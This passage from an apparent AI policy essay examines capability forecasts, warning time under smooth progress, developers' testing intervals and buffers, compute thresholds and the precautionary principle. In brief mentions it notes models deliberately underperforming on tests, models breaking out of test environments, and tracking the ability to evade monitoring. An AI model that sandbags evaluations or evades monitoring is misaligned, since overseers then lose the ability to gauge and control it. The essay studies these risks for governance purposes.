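These misses are not fully independent. MATH, MMLU and the Olympiad all depend on language models getting better at reasoning, so a forecaster who underrated that improvement would have been wrong on all three. In 2022 the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Accuracy on the tournament's short-run questions had no clear link to beliefs about extinction, so the questions resolved so far don't help policymakers decide which group to believe.

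Unlike the other rows of the table, the last one concerns work. In early 2025 METR had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks on software they knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI for each. Economists and machine-learning researchers expected AI to cut the time by more than a third. AI made the programmers slower, though they believed afterwards that it had sped them up. Later tools seem to save time, according to METR's progress report, but by early 2026 the trial had become unreliable, partly because some programmers refused to take part or held back work they expected AI to speed up. Those who refused had the most to gain from AI, so the raw numbers probably understate the benefit.

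In a study the Forecasting Research Institute published in July 2025, 46 specialists in biosecurity and biology put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. They raised that estimate to 1.5% if AI could match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most did not expect this before 2030, but when the institute had existing models tested, one already matched the virologists. The forecast had again underestimated progress on a benchmark, but this time the specialists had said that reaching the benchmark would increase their estimate of a real danger fivefold.

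The institute's June 2026 update, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, asked about a much broader milestone, AI that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Among those assuming that it arrives this century, the median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. Nobody can score these forecasts for years. Requiring every occupation makes the date later, because the slowest one determines it. The institute also collected the answers in April and May, before the summer, when Amodei saw progress speed up. Given the forecasting record, a legislator could reasonably discount the dates, but that record consists mostly of tests with right answers, and on the one real-world question in the table, the experts were too optimistic about AI.

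### How often technological trends break

Forecasters who distrust both trend lines and panels can look at how often progress in other technologies has departed from its past course. AI Impacts, a research project on the long-term effects of AI, spent several years studying this, and Katja Grace reported the results in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020). The team examined 38 trends, such as ship size, artillery range and explosive power, and measured each departure by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it delivered at once.

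About a third of the trends contained at least one large and robust jump, worth more than a hundred years of progress. Just over half contained a jump of any kind, including smaller and less certain ones. These fractions are upper limits, because the team looked for trends that seemed likely to have jumped. The large jumps came from ten events, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the first nuclear weapons. On average, each trend had a large jump about once per thousand years, but these jumps accounted for around 14% of all the progress. Computer chess, the closest case to modern AI, improved steadily from 1984 to 2018, except for a jump in 2008 worth four years of progress.

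So large jumps are rare in any given year but still too important to ignore. The numbers are hard to apply to AI, though, because AI Impacts counted only departures from trend worth at least ten years of progress. On Epoch AI's index, ten years of progress at 14 points a year would be 140 points, and the frontier has risen by only about 40 since GPT-4. When a trend moves this fast, an advance can overwhelm institutions even if it is far too small to count as a discontinuity under that definition.

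### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations and described it as a leap in both finding and exploiting software flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the two skills separately and reached a different conclusion about each.

The group combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into an index of how well models exploit known flaws. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, was about three months ahead.

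Scoring rules don't seem to explain these gains, because some of the largest came on tests that give partial credit, such as one that counts how many steps a model completes, out of 16, towards control of a browser. Judging by the public scores, the gain was also specific to hacking. GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5, the two models that led Epoch AI's general index that spring, were both within two points of its trend line.

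Part of the advance also happened during the development of one model, Mythos Preview. An early version performed much like GPT-5.5, but the version partners received in April was far better. Outsiders who had tested only the early version concluded, correctly for that version, that little had changed. Others missed the difference because both models scored near the maximum on older benchmarks.

In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz argues that Mythos does not break the trend once one allows for its greater size and the time that had passed. He adds that the renewed ability to build larger models is effectively a break in itself, and that hacking skill had now crossed a threshold where it became frightening. His explanation fits the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, where the UK's AI Security Institute found continued improvement on self-contained hacking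 puzzles but significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. On one simulated network, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had completed it once. As with p^L in the case of arithmetic, a moderate gain on each step can be enough for a model to sometimes complete a chain that earlier models never completed.

So exploit development did jump ahead of its trend, by months rather than years, and that was enough for whole attacks to start succeeding.

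The evidence on finding software flaws looks more dramatic but is weaker. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 large organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to look for them. If earlier models could have found the same flaws, the spike came from redirected effort, and there are signs that they could. The start-up AISLE reported that even some small open models recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos. In curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

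Nobody has published a test in which an older model and Mythos Preview search the same fresh code with the same budget, which would settle this. Epoch AI thinks the real gains may be fewer false alarms and better identification of which flaws matter, which would save a lot of human time. The cause hardly matters to a defender deciding how fast to patch, because the flaws are now known, but it matters for forecasting, because a large budget can be spent again next year but will not necessarily grow as fast as it did in one spring.

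### Open problems in mathematics

Among recent counts, the sharpest break from trend is in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, an analysis that djbinder posted on LessWrong in early December 2026, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in six months. The previous record for a full year was four, and the total from 1992 through 2025 was below 32. At that earlier average rate, resolving 32 problems would have taken more than 34 years. This exceeds AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, whereas Mythos's seven months fell far short of it.

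A steady rise in underlying ability can still produce such a count. In the formula behind Epoch AI's index, a steady rise in ability multiplies a model's odds of success by the same factor in each period. If a model starts with a 1% chance of solving each of 100 equally hard problems, and its odds grow tenfold every six months, it would be expected to solve 1 at the start, 9 after six months, 50 after a year and 91 after eighteen months. Real problems vary in difficulty, which would spread the rise out. But a list of famous open problems leaves out everything that people found manageable, so AI solves almost none of them while it catches up with the best mathematicians and starts to solve more once it passes them.

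Other evidence favours this reading over a sudden new ability. Epoch AI's April study found that progress on mathematics benchmarks sped up with the reasoning models of 2024, well before the six months in question. In September, GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the group's mathematics index, four points above the model's general score. The models also did not succeed through a narrow trick. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples, which disprove a conjecture with a single case, made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

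Companies redirecting effort to these problems surely contributed as well. A company has little reason to spend heavily on famous conjectures until its models have solved one. The count records the problems solved but not the attempts or computing time behind them. Running a 2025 model on the same 32 problems with a 2026 budget would show how much of the change came from higher spending. A 2025 model would suit this test because it has never seen the solutions.

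None of the usual forecasts would have given the right date. Extrapolating from the number of solved problems would have predicted about one a year. Benchmarks showed that ability was rising quickly, but not how much more ability the open problems required, because nobody can measure a problem's difficulty for AI until some model begins to solve it.

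## How much warning smooth progress gives, and what that means for each policy

Even if the critics of emergence are right and every dangerous ability improves smoothly on some measure, governments would still have to notice the improvement and respond before the ability reached a dangerous level. A smooth trend can be too fast for that. A rough calculation shows how much time they would have.

### Warning time on a smooth trend

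Take a measure of ability that doubles every d months, such as the length of the tasks a model can finish. Somebody decides at what level the ability becomes dangerous and sets an alarm at 1/k of that level. The warning time is then

W = d · log₂(k)

because log₂(k) is the number of doublings between the alarm and the danger. If d is 4 months and the alarm sits at a quarter of the dangerous level, two doublings remain, which take 8 months.

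Those 8 months assume that somebody measures the ability continuously. If testers check only every 6 months, a model can score just under the alarm level in one round, which in the worst case leaves 2 months of warning after the next. Improvements also come as separate releases, and a single release that improves the ability fourfold can go from just under the alarm level to the dangerous level at once. That leaves no warning, even if the trend over ten years of releases looks smooth.

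These inputs are illustrative. Nobody has established what length of hacking task a model must be able to finish to be dangerous, and task length may be the wrong measure of biological weapons risk.

The formula also works in reverse, for a government that knows how much time it needs. Let T be the months between tests, R the months it takes to respond, and E an allowance for error. The alarm must then satisfy

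k ≥ 2^((T + R + E)/d)

With d at 4, T and R at 6, and E at 3, k has to be at least 13.5, so the alarm must go off below a thirteenth of the dangerous level. Monthly tests reduce k to about 5.7. Testing more often is usually better than setting the alarm very low, because a very low alarm will go off for many models that are nowhere near dangerous, and each false alarm wastes money and damages credibility.

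METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives measured doubling times for the length of software tasks that AI models can complete. The table applies them to an alarm set at a quarter of the dangerous level, with tests every 183 days.

| Doubling time | Where the figure comes from | Warning time | Left in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | Trend since 2019 | 392 days | 209 days |
| 161 days | Upper end of the confidence interval for the trend since 2023 | 322 days | 139 days |
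| 131 days | Trend since 2023 | 262 days | 79 days |
| 107 days | Lower end of that interval | 214 days | 31 days |
| 89 days | Trend since 2024 | 178 days | None |
| 66 days | Trend since 2023 at twice the speed | 131 days | None |

All six rows describe smooth exponential growth. In the last two, a model could go from below the alarm level to the dangerous level between tests.

The table leaves out errors in measuring the model, which can be as large as the warning time. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval of 170 to 729. If the true figure was 729, the model was about 1.2 doublings ahead of the estimate, or five months at one doubling every 131 days, and the 79 days of warning in the table would already have passed. The longest tasks are a weak point because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and had to estimate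 the times for the others.

Choices in the analysis also matter, though less. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting one modelling mistake lowered the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, or about six weeks of progress. The mistake would have set off an alarm too early, which is safer than too late. A full evaluation also takes at least one or two weeks, and METR skips some releases.

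The actual warning time could be longer than the table suggests. Naam argues that models do far worse at messy work in real organisations than on benchmarks. If that is right, an alarm based on METR's tasks would go off early for dangers that depend on such work. A regulator can't count on that extra time for hacking, though, because breaking into a computer network is fairly close to what METR tests.

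### When the doublings get shorter

The formula treats d as constant, but the main worry of 2026 is that AI is speeding up AI research. METR's central estimate was that progress at Anthropic had become roughly twice as fast. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4-fold when models from other laboratories are included. If time horizons sped up by the same factors, the 262 days of warning in the table would shrink to 238 days at 1.1-fold, 187 at 1.4-fold, and 90 at 2.9-fold. A regulator who chose an alarm level before this speed-up might not know for months which figure applied.

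If each doubling takes a fraction r of the time the last one took, the warning time is

W = d · (1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r)

where n = log₂(k), the number of doublings left, and d is now the length of the next one. With d at 4 months and r at 0.8, an alarm at a quarter of the dangerous level gives 7.2 months where the steady trend gave 8. An alarm at a sixteenth gives 11.8 months where it had given 16. However low the alarm, the warning can never exceed d/(1 − r), which here is 20 months. Setting the alarm lower therefore buys less and less time, and slowing the trend becomes the more useful measure.

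It is unsettled whether doubling times will keep shortening. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) describes the feedback loop in which more capable models supply more research labour, adding to the total research effort that produces more capable models. He thinks METR's findings are strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had expected, but weaker evidence that progress would then keep accelerating, because researchers might run short of computing power for experiments. METR had found no foreseeable bottleneck of that kind. Even if progress doesn't accelerate again, one speed-up is enough to make an alarm set for the earlier pace obsolete.

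### What smooth curves don't reveal

A warning time also assumes that testers know what the model can do. Late discovery breaks that assumption, and it survives every finding of smoothness, because the curves show only what models did with the prompts and tools that the testers happened to use. If users later find a way to raise the ability by a factor g, the warning shrinks to

W = d · log₂(k/g)

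With d and k both at 4, a twofold gain removes 4 of the 8 months of warning, and a fourfold gain removes all 8. A better prompt or tool can produce such a gain without any change to the model's parameters.

The best-known attempt to size such gains is a survey by Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. It covers five kinds of improvement made after the initial training:

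- tools, such as a web browser;
- prompting methods;
- scaffolding, meaning software that lets a model act in many steps and check its work;
- selecting the best of several answers;
- generating new data for further training.

Different techniques help on different tasks, so the survey converts each gain into how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement. Most techniques were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in compute, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, so a wide range of people could do it, including many whom no regulator monitors. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and the results they gathered come from models that are now far behind. The survey also leaves open how much the techniques add when combined.

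When METR moved its tests to different software in January 2026, it ran five models under both set-ups. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164 minutes. If horizons double every 131 days, changes of that size equal two or three months of progress, though part of them is noise. On the newer set of tasks, the two set-ups gave nearly the same results for the three models compared. Switching between competent set-ups evidently matters much less than adding a technique nobody had used before.

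Reinforcement learning is a far larger source of hidden gains. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on this later stage. Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. According to his figures, as given in a Japanese summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 have the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of general ability. That index and Epoch AI's both place Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130. If their points are also about the same size, the 15.5-point gap is equivalent to more than a year of recent progress. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either model but scored only 137, so a regulator who watched loss alone would have ranked it above o1.

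Extra computing while a model is in use can also bring out a rare success. Suppose a model breaks into a certain system in 1% of attempts, and each attempt is independent. A test with ten attempts has a 90% chance of recording no success. An attacker who uses the same model and can tell when an attempt works has a 63% chance of getting in at least once with 100 attempts and a 99% chance with 500.

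Testers can make it less common to discover a model's abilities late by trying hard to bring them out before release, allowing a margin for what they miss, and testing again when new techniques appear. They can do all of this without taking a view on whether scaling curves bend sharply.

### Intervals and buffers in developers' frameworks

Companies that train frontier models have put versions of this calculation into their safety frameworks. Most of the early frameworks used effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. Under its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic would test for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute and also every three months. It aimed to detect the danger while a dangerous model was still a sixfold increase away. Under its December 2023 framework, OpenAI would test after every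 doubling of effective compute. Google DeepMind, in its May 2024 framework, aimed to test after every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

Anthropic's sixfold buffer leaves little room in the worst case. A model that barely passes one test can grow fourfold before the next, which leaves only a 1.5-fold increase before the buffer runs out. Amodei told the Senate in 2023 that the combined growth of chips, chip speed and algorithms was about six- to twentyfold a year. At those rates, a 1.5-fold increase takes between 1.6 and 2.7 months. One technique of the kind Davidson and colleagues surveyed, equivalent to a fivefold increase in compute, would use up almost all of the buffer.

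Testing after each set increase in compute helps when a company scales up quickly, because the tests become more frequent as training speeds up. Testing after a set number of months can detect improvements from prompting and tools, which continue even when compute does not increase. Anthropic lengthened its calendar interval to six months in 2024, which made thorough testing easier but reduced the worst-case warning by three months.

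Anthropic's policy has since moved towards scheduled reports. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, explains that the company now commits to a risk report every three to six months. The reports cover all its public models, and internal ones if Anthropic decides that they could add significantly to the risk. The weak point is that decision, because an internal model whose risk the company wrongly judges to be insignificant is left out of the report, and may meanwhile be doing research on its successor.

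Anthropic doesn't rely fully on smooth progress either. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that misaligned models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but lists as a limitation of that argument the possibility that relevant abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". Anthropic therefore still treats sudden change, the premise that Schaeffer and colleagues challenged in 2023, as a reason to doubt its own safety case.

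Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI improves. On 9 November, the company judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met this threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. The next day, it told investors in an amended share prospectus that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). By acting on forecasts, a company can recover warning time it would otherwise lose between tests.

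It may still have been late. METR found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July were already past its early warning threshold. If METR is right, and the two thresholds are the same, the delay was 118 days, almost long enough for a doubling at the 131-day rate. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations, so more access alone might not have settled the question sooner.

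### Google DeepMind's continuity assumption

Intervals and buffers make sense only if abilities don't jump past them. Google DeepMind states this premise openly in its safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). The plan relies on what it calls approximate continuity, the expectation that there will be no "large discontinuous jumps in general AI capabilities" as long as inputs such as compute and research effort increase fairly gradually.

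Shah and colleagues conclude from this that the company can test its safety methods on today's models and correct them as abilities grow. They also conclude that, for now, it need only prepare for what could plausibly arise over the next several increases in scale, not for arbitrarily powerful AI. If AI went in a single step from current chatbots to a system that made all human labour obsolete, they think developers would very likely have failed to foresee some major problem.

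The assumption allows for fast progress. Shah and colleagues explicitly decline to assume any limit on progress per month or year. In the same list of assumptions, they find it plausible that automated research will start a runaway feedback loop and leave "very little calendar time" to notice problems and react. Progress can be continuous relative to compute and research effort even if both grow extremely fast. They respond that AI may have to take over part of the safety work, so that R in the formula shrinks along with d.

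Continuity is also fairly easy to defend because it applies to general ability, which leaves room for jumps in single skills. The sudden switches that Zhao, Baherwani and their colleagues found in small models concern particular tasks, and averaging scores over many tasks hides them. The assumption is less reassuring to someone worried about one dangerous skill, since a model could be on trend overall and well ahead of the trend in hacking, as Claude Mythos Preview was.

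The assumption also holds only if inputs grow gradually, which is partly a company's own choice. A developer that trains its next model with thirty times the compute of the last no longer meets that condition. Anderljung and colleagues' advice to avoid large jumps between models is in effect advice to keep meeting it.

### Six policies and the premises they need

If most reported jumps are effects of the scoring rule, each policy loses a different part of its case.

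| Policy | Premises it needs | What it loses if jumps are metric effects | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause on training | Short warning, and useful work to do in the time gained | The claim that any larger model may hold a dangerous surprise | Time for slow institutions to catch up |
| Pacing and limits on AI improving AI | Short warning, and a way to measure progress | Very little | More time between alarm and danger |
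| Compute threshold | A rough link between compute and ability, and difficulty in predicting particular abilities | Part of the case for heavy duties based on size alone | An early list of models to examine |
| Licensing | Late discovery, and harm that is hard to undo | Part of the case for licences to train | The case for licences to release |
| Testing before release | Late discovery | The claim that tests on the previous model reveal nothing | Its main purpose |
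| Incident reporting | Late discovery, and small failures that come before large ones | Nothing | Its whole case, which gets stronger |

Smooth progress weakens the case for **a pause** the most. Sharp jumps with scale were the best reason to stop companies from training larger models, rather than let them train the models and delay release. Without the jumps, advocates have to argue that smooth progress still gives too little warning, and that argument depends on what people would do with the extra months a pause would provide.

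A pause can also produce the jump it was meant to prevent. If companies stopped training for six months but kept buying chips and improving algorithms, then at the six- to twentyfold yearly growth that Amodei described, they could restart with a model trained on 2.4 to 4.5 times the effective compute they would have used when they stopped. A single release could then exceed the fourfold interval between Anthropic's early tests. A pause that also covers research and chip purchases avoids this problem but is much harder to enforce. A pause on training alone would need to require companies to resume in small steps.

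**Pacing** is the policy best suited to smooth progress. Because warning time is proportional to d, halving the speed of progress doubles the warning for every ability on the trend, even those nobody has set an alarm for. Pacing doesn't help with abilities that a model already has but nobody has found.

The hard part of pacing AI development is choosing which measure to limit. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published his company's pretraining loss back to GPT-3.5. He proposed that laboratories adopt "common limits" based on loss, the most predictable quantity in the field, and on other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a set milestone.

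Kaplan welcomed the data and agreed that loss is an excellent research tool, but thought it had serious drawbacks as a limit. It doesn't capture the effect of reinforcement learning, and a company can shift the number by changing how it trains the model or formats the test, according to oaoage. A cap on loss could also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. He would rather track several measures, including general ability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The o1 figures support his main point, since a company that stopped at GPT-4o's loss could still have gained 15 points on the index.

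Limits on AI improving AI require a different measurement again. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its compute. These limits guard against a shrinking d, so a jump in a benchmark doesn't affect the case for them. Evidence that the speed-up is closer to 1.1-fold than 2.9-fold, or that it stops at some bottleneck, would weaken that case. But these figures come from inside the companies, so the outsiders who would set the limits can't yet check the speed-up for themselves. Anthropic defended its redactions to METR's assessment by saying that the details could help other developers.

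**Licensing** can apply to releasing a model or to training one, and the two depend on predictability in nearly opposite ways. The case for licensing release requires only that a finished model may have dangerous abilities and that the company can't easily take it back, which is certainly true once people have copied its parameters. To license training, an official must judge a model that doesn't exist yet. If abilities were wholly unpredictable, the official would have no basis for a decision and could only refuse everyone or guess. Unpredictability therefore makes training licences hardest to administer, even though it also makes them seem most urgent. Smooth trends reduce the urgency and give the official some evidence, such as forecasts from smaller models.

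The case for **testing before release** rests on abilities being discovered late, and depends very little on whether they appear suddenly. If progress is smooth, the last model's results are a useful guide to the next one's, so testers can concentrate on abilities close to the alarm level. Testing only at release is still too little, because the model may already have been used internally for months and users have not yet found better ways to draw out what it can do. The repeated assessments after release that Anderljung and colleagues proposed are needed whether or not progress is smooth.

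**Incident reporting** is more useful when capabilities improve smoothly. If models get better at breaking out of test environments gradually, they will usually cause small, containable failures before large ones, and a regulator who collects reports of the small ones gets a warning that no benchmark provides. If abilities arrived abruptly, the first incident might already be a disaster. Reports are also one of the few ways to discover abilities that nobody had thought to test for. The reporting deadlines, 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, are short compared with even the shortest positive warning time in the table of doubling times. Finding out what caused an incident and whether other models share the fault takes longer.

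### The dispute over compute thresholds

Compute thresholds have drawn the most detailed criticism. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher then at Cohere, was one of the 24 contributors to *Frontier AI Regulation*. A year later, in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she concluded that the thresholds in force were shortsighted and unlikely to reduce risk.

Hooker mainly objects that the relation between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes fast. Smaller models regularly overtake larger ones as data and methods improve. Training compute also doesn't account for much of what developers do afterwards, such as fine-tuning a model, giving it tools, or letting it use more computing power to answer a question. She also argues that unpredictability, which others use to justify thresholds, counts against them. If nobody can say which abilities appear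 at which scale, she says, nobody has grounds for drawing a line at 10²⁶ FLOP in particular. If governments do use thresholds, she wants them to update the thresholds as the technology changes and to combine compute with other indicators of risk.

Davidson and colleagues estimate in their survey that some techniques are worth a fivefold increase in training compute on certain tasks, and others a twentyfold increase. With a fivefold gain, a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would perform on those tasks like one trained with 10²⁶, California's threshold. With a twentyfold gain, 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would be enough, which is also below the European threshold of 10²⁵. Better training data would lower these figures further.

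In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend the thresholds as an initial filter that regulators can use to find general-purpose models that deserve a closer look. They agree that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk and think it should not determine by itself which safeguards a developer must adopt. Crossing a threshold would trigger a notification and then evaluations, whose results would determine what happens next.

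For that purpose, compute has advantages that no other measure has. It correlates with ability, a company can calculate it before training begins, and outsiders can verify it. A benchmark score is closer to what a regulator cares about, but it is available only after the model is built, and developers can train the model for the test or make it underperform deliberately. Heim and Koessler also expect regulators to update the compute threshold and add other measures as the technology changes.

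Much of this disagreement is about what happens once a model crosses the threshold. If the threshold is a filter that triggers only a form and some tests, it can catch some harmless models without much harm, so Hooker's uncertainty matters little. The same uncertainty is a serious objection to a threshold that triggers bans, audits or liability, as in SB 1047. It is also an objection to the filter if officials assume that models below the threshold are safe, which was Newsom's worry about a false sense of security.

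If apparent jumps come from how ability is measured, then ability rises steadily on both sides of the 10²⁶ compute threshold, and the threshold is a convention, like a speed limit, rather than a natural boundary. Such conventions can work well if someone revises them. Anderljung and colleagues expected the definition to become more precise over time. Once regulators had identified systems with dangerous abilities, they could look for the training runs likely to reproduce those abilities, including runs well behind the frontier. To do so, they would need forecasts of particular dangerous abilities, but researchers have so far made such specific forecasts mostly for mathematics, programming and exam questions.

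### From a smooth metric to no rules

The opposite mistake is to conclude from a smooth curve that governments need no rules. Few people say this outright, but Schaeffer came close when he suggested that people could perhaps stop worrying about the emergence described in FLI's letter, and the House committee leaned the same way when it used the word "debunked". The conclusion also requires that someone can pick the smooth measure in advance, that the measure tracks the harm, that the trend leaves enough time to act, and that companies will respond without being made to.

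The claim about tracking the harm can be false even when measurement is perfect. In the earlier example of a 20-step attack, success rose from 12% to 82% as the error rate on each step fell from 10% to 1%. If that error rate halves steadily every 131 days, this change takes about 14 months. A regulator who plotted only the error rate per step would see a straight line on a logarithmic chart, even as attacks on a hospital's network went from rarely working to working most of the time.

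Legislation can also take effect too late. New York's lawmakers passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. In those 18 months, a measure that doubles every 131 days grows about eighteenfold. For the law to be in force before an ability growing at that rate became dangerous, lawmakers would have had to pass it when models were at about a twentieth of the dangerous level, and start drafting it well before that. Officials can issue an emergency order faster, but if they write it in a few weeks, they have less time to understand what they are regulating.

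Smooth progress also doesn't give a company a reason to slow down. A predictable return on compute makes the next model a safer investment, as Ganguli and colleagues argued in 2022, and competitors can see the same trend. If the harm falls on people who are neither customers nor shareholders, a company may go ahead even if it foresees that harm perfectly.

The sceptics' inference is partly right, though. If an ability is improving along a measurable trend, a government need not impose the full burden of a rule on every large model today. It can pass a law now whose heaviest duties apply only once models reach a higher level of ability, and require tests frequent enough to detect them approaching it. This can work when progress is smooth, as long as the legislature acts before the alarm is raised, but it would have been nearly useless against the sudden, unforeseeable abilities that people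 feared in 2023.

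## What forecasting evidence would justify acting before harm is shown

A law that reserves its heaviest duties for more capable AI systems still commits a government to act before anyone has shown harm. Someone must decide how good a forecast has to be to trigger those duties, or to justify a stricter measure such as a pause. Environmental lawyers have debated a similar question for decades under the name of the precautionary principle.

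### Weak and strong precaution

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein arranges versions of the precautionary principle from weak to strong. Under a weak version in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, governments may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Sunstein thinks this is close to a truism, useful mainly against companies that demand proof of harm before they accept a rule. The strong version requires regulators to act against any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high.

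Both the weak and strong versions appear in the debate about AI. Even as he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, which is the weak version. In 2023, FLI demanded that developers build powerful systems only once they are confident the effects will be good, which is close to the strong version.

Sunstein objects that the strong version gives no guidance. Every option carries some risk, including doing nothing, so a rule against taking risks forbids every option. A larger training run might produce a model that helps someone make a weapon, but a pause might delay a medicine or let a hostile state take the lead. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they consider one danger at a time, and because the possible losses from a new technology come to mind more easily than the benefits. He observes that governments are cautious about some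 risks and not others. Europe has been stricter than the United States about hormones in beef but less strict about mad cow disease.

One common reply is to require a minimum amount of evidence before the precautionary principle applies. The philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, finds this inadequate because the evidence that a precaution would itself cause harm may also meet that minimum. He proposes proportionality instead, which requires consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that a version of the principle that justifies a measure must not also count against it under the same standards of harm and evidence. Efficiency means choosing the less costly of the measures that meet the consistency requirement.

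Steel argues, for example, that climate change could severely harm many millions of people, while an effective carbon tax would cost an estimated 1% to 3.5% of the world's output by 2050. A rule to take precautions against plausible catastrophes therefore supports the tax and does not also oppose it because of its cost.

A duty to report safety test results would easily pass the consistency requirement, but a pause by the United States alone might not. Amodei fears that an authoritarian state could develop powerful AI first. If the evidence for that danger is as good as the evidence for losing control of AI, the same version of the principle gives reasons both for and against the pause. Supporters of a pause would have to show that the danger from an authoritarian state is less plausible or less severe than losing control of AI, or reduce it through an international agreement.

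According to a review of Steel's book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, he never defines "catastrophic", so it is unclear how to compare a catastrophe for health with one for the economy. The review also warns that regulators could count the same harm more than once if scientists interpret their results cautiously and officials then apply a cautious rule to them. This could easily happen with AI if a company raised its estimate of a danger to be safe and a regulator who didn't know this added a further margin. It would be better for forecasters to give their best estimate and its uncertainty, and for officials to add the caution openly when they decide.

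*Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs, 2011) defends the strong version because it shifts the burden of proof to companies, which makes them research the risks of their own products. This is a good argument for AI, where developers know far more about their models than anyone else does. But nobody can yet give a robust, quantified assurance that a model will avoid a particular harmful behaviour, so requiring one would amount to a ban.

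### The evidence dilemma

The first *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), to which 96 experts contributed, says governments face an "evidence dilemma". Measures based on limited evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared or even make it impossible to reduce the risk, for instance after "sudden leaps in AI capabilities". Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the report, added a note at the front because the evidence had changed before publication. The report was finished on 5 December 2024, and before it came out in January, OpenAI announced results for its o3 model, including a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that Bengio had until recently thought was out of reach.

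In the summary of the second report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) restate the dilemma without mentioning leaps. They base it instead on how the best models improve noticeably from month to month, while evidence about their risks accumulates slowly and major laws take years.

The 2026 report still treats unpredictability as a problem. It says that specific abilities can emerge unpredictably while overall performance improves steadily, and that researchers disagree about how unpredictable these abilities are. It also says it is unclear whether new methods will make them easier to forecast. The report's evidence ends in December 2025, before the hint method, which its inventors haven't tried on dangerous abilities.

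Forecasts of the general pace are no more settled. The report presents four scenarios for 2030 as plausible, from a standstill to a dramatic acceleration. In a pilot study it cites, the median AI expert gave a 20% chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. The report also projected that AI would complete software tasks lasting several days by 2030, assuming that task length doubles about every seven months. METR had measured a much faster pace by January 2026, a month before the report came out.

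### How much evidence a costly policy needs

Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and 16 colleagues would set a high standard of evidence for the most burdensome rules, which their 2024 statement, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, calls "highly committal policy". They warn that significant legislation may do more harm than good if lawmakers don't clearly understand the risks it addresses. They ask for better knowledge of those risks, more transparency about how companies design and develop AI, and better technical tools.

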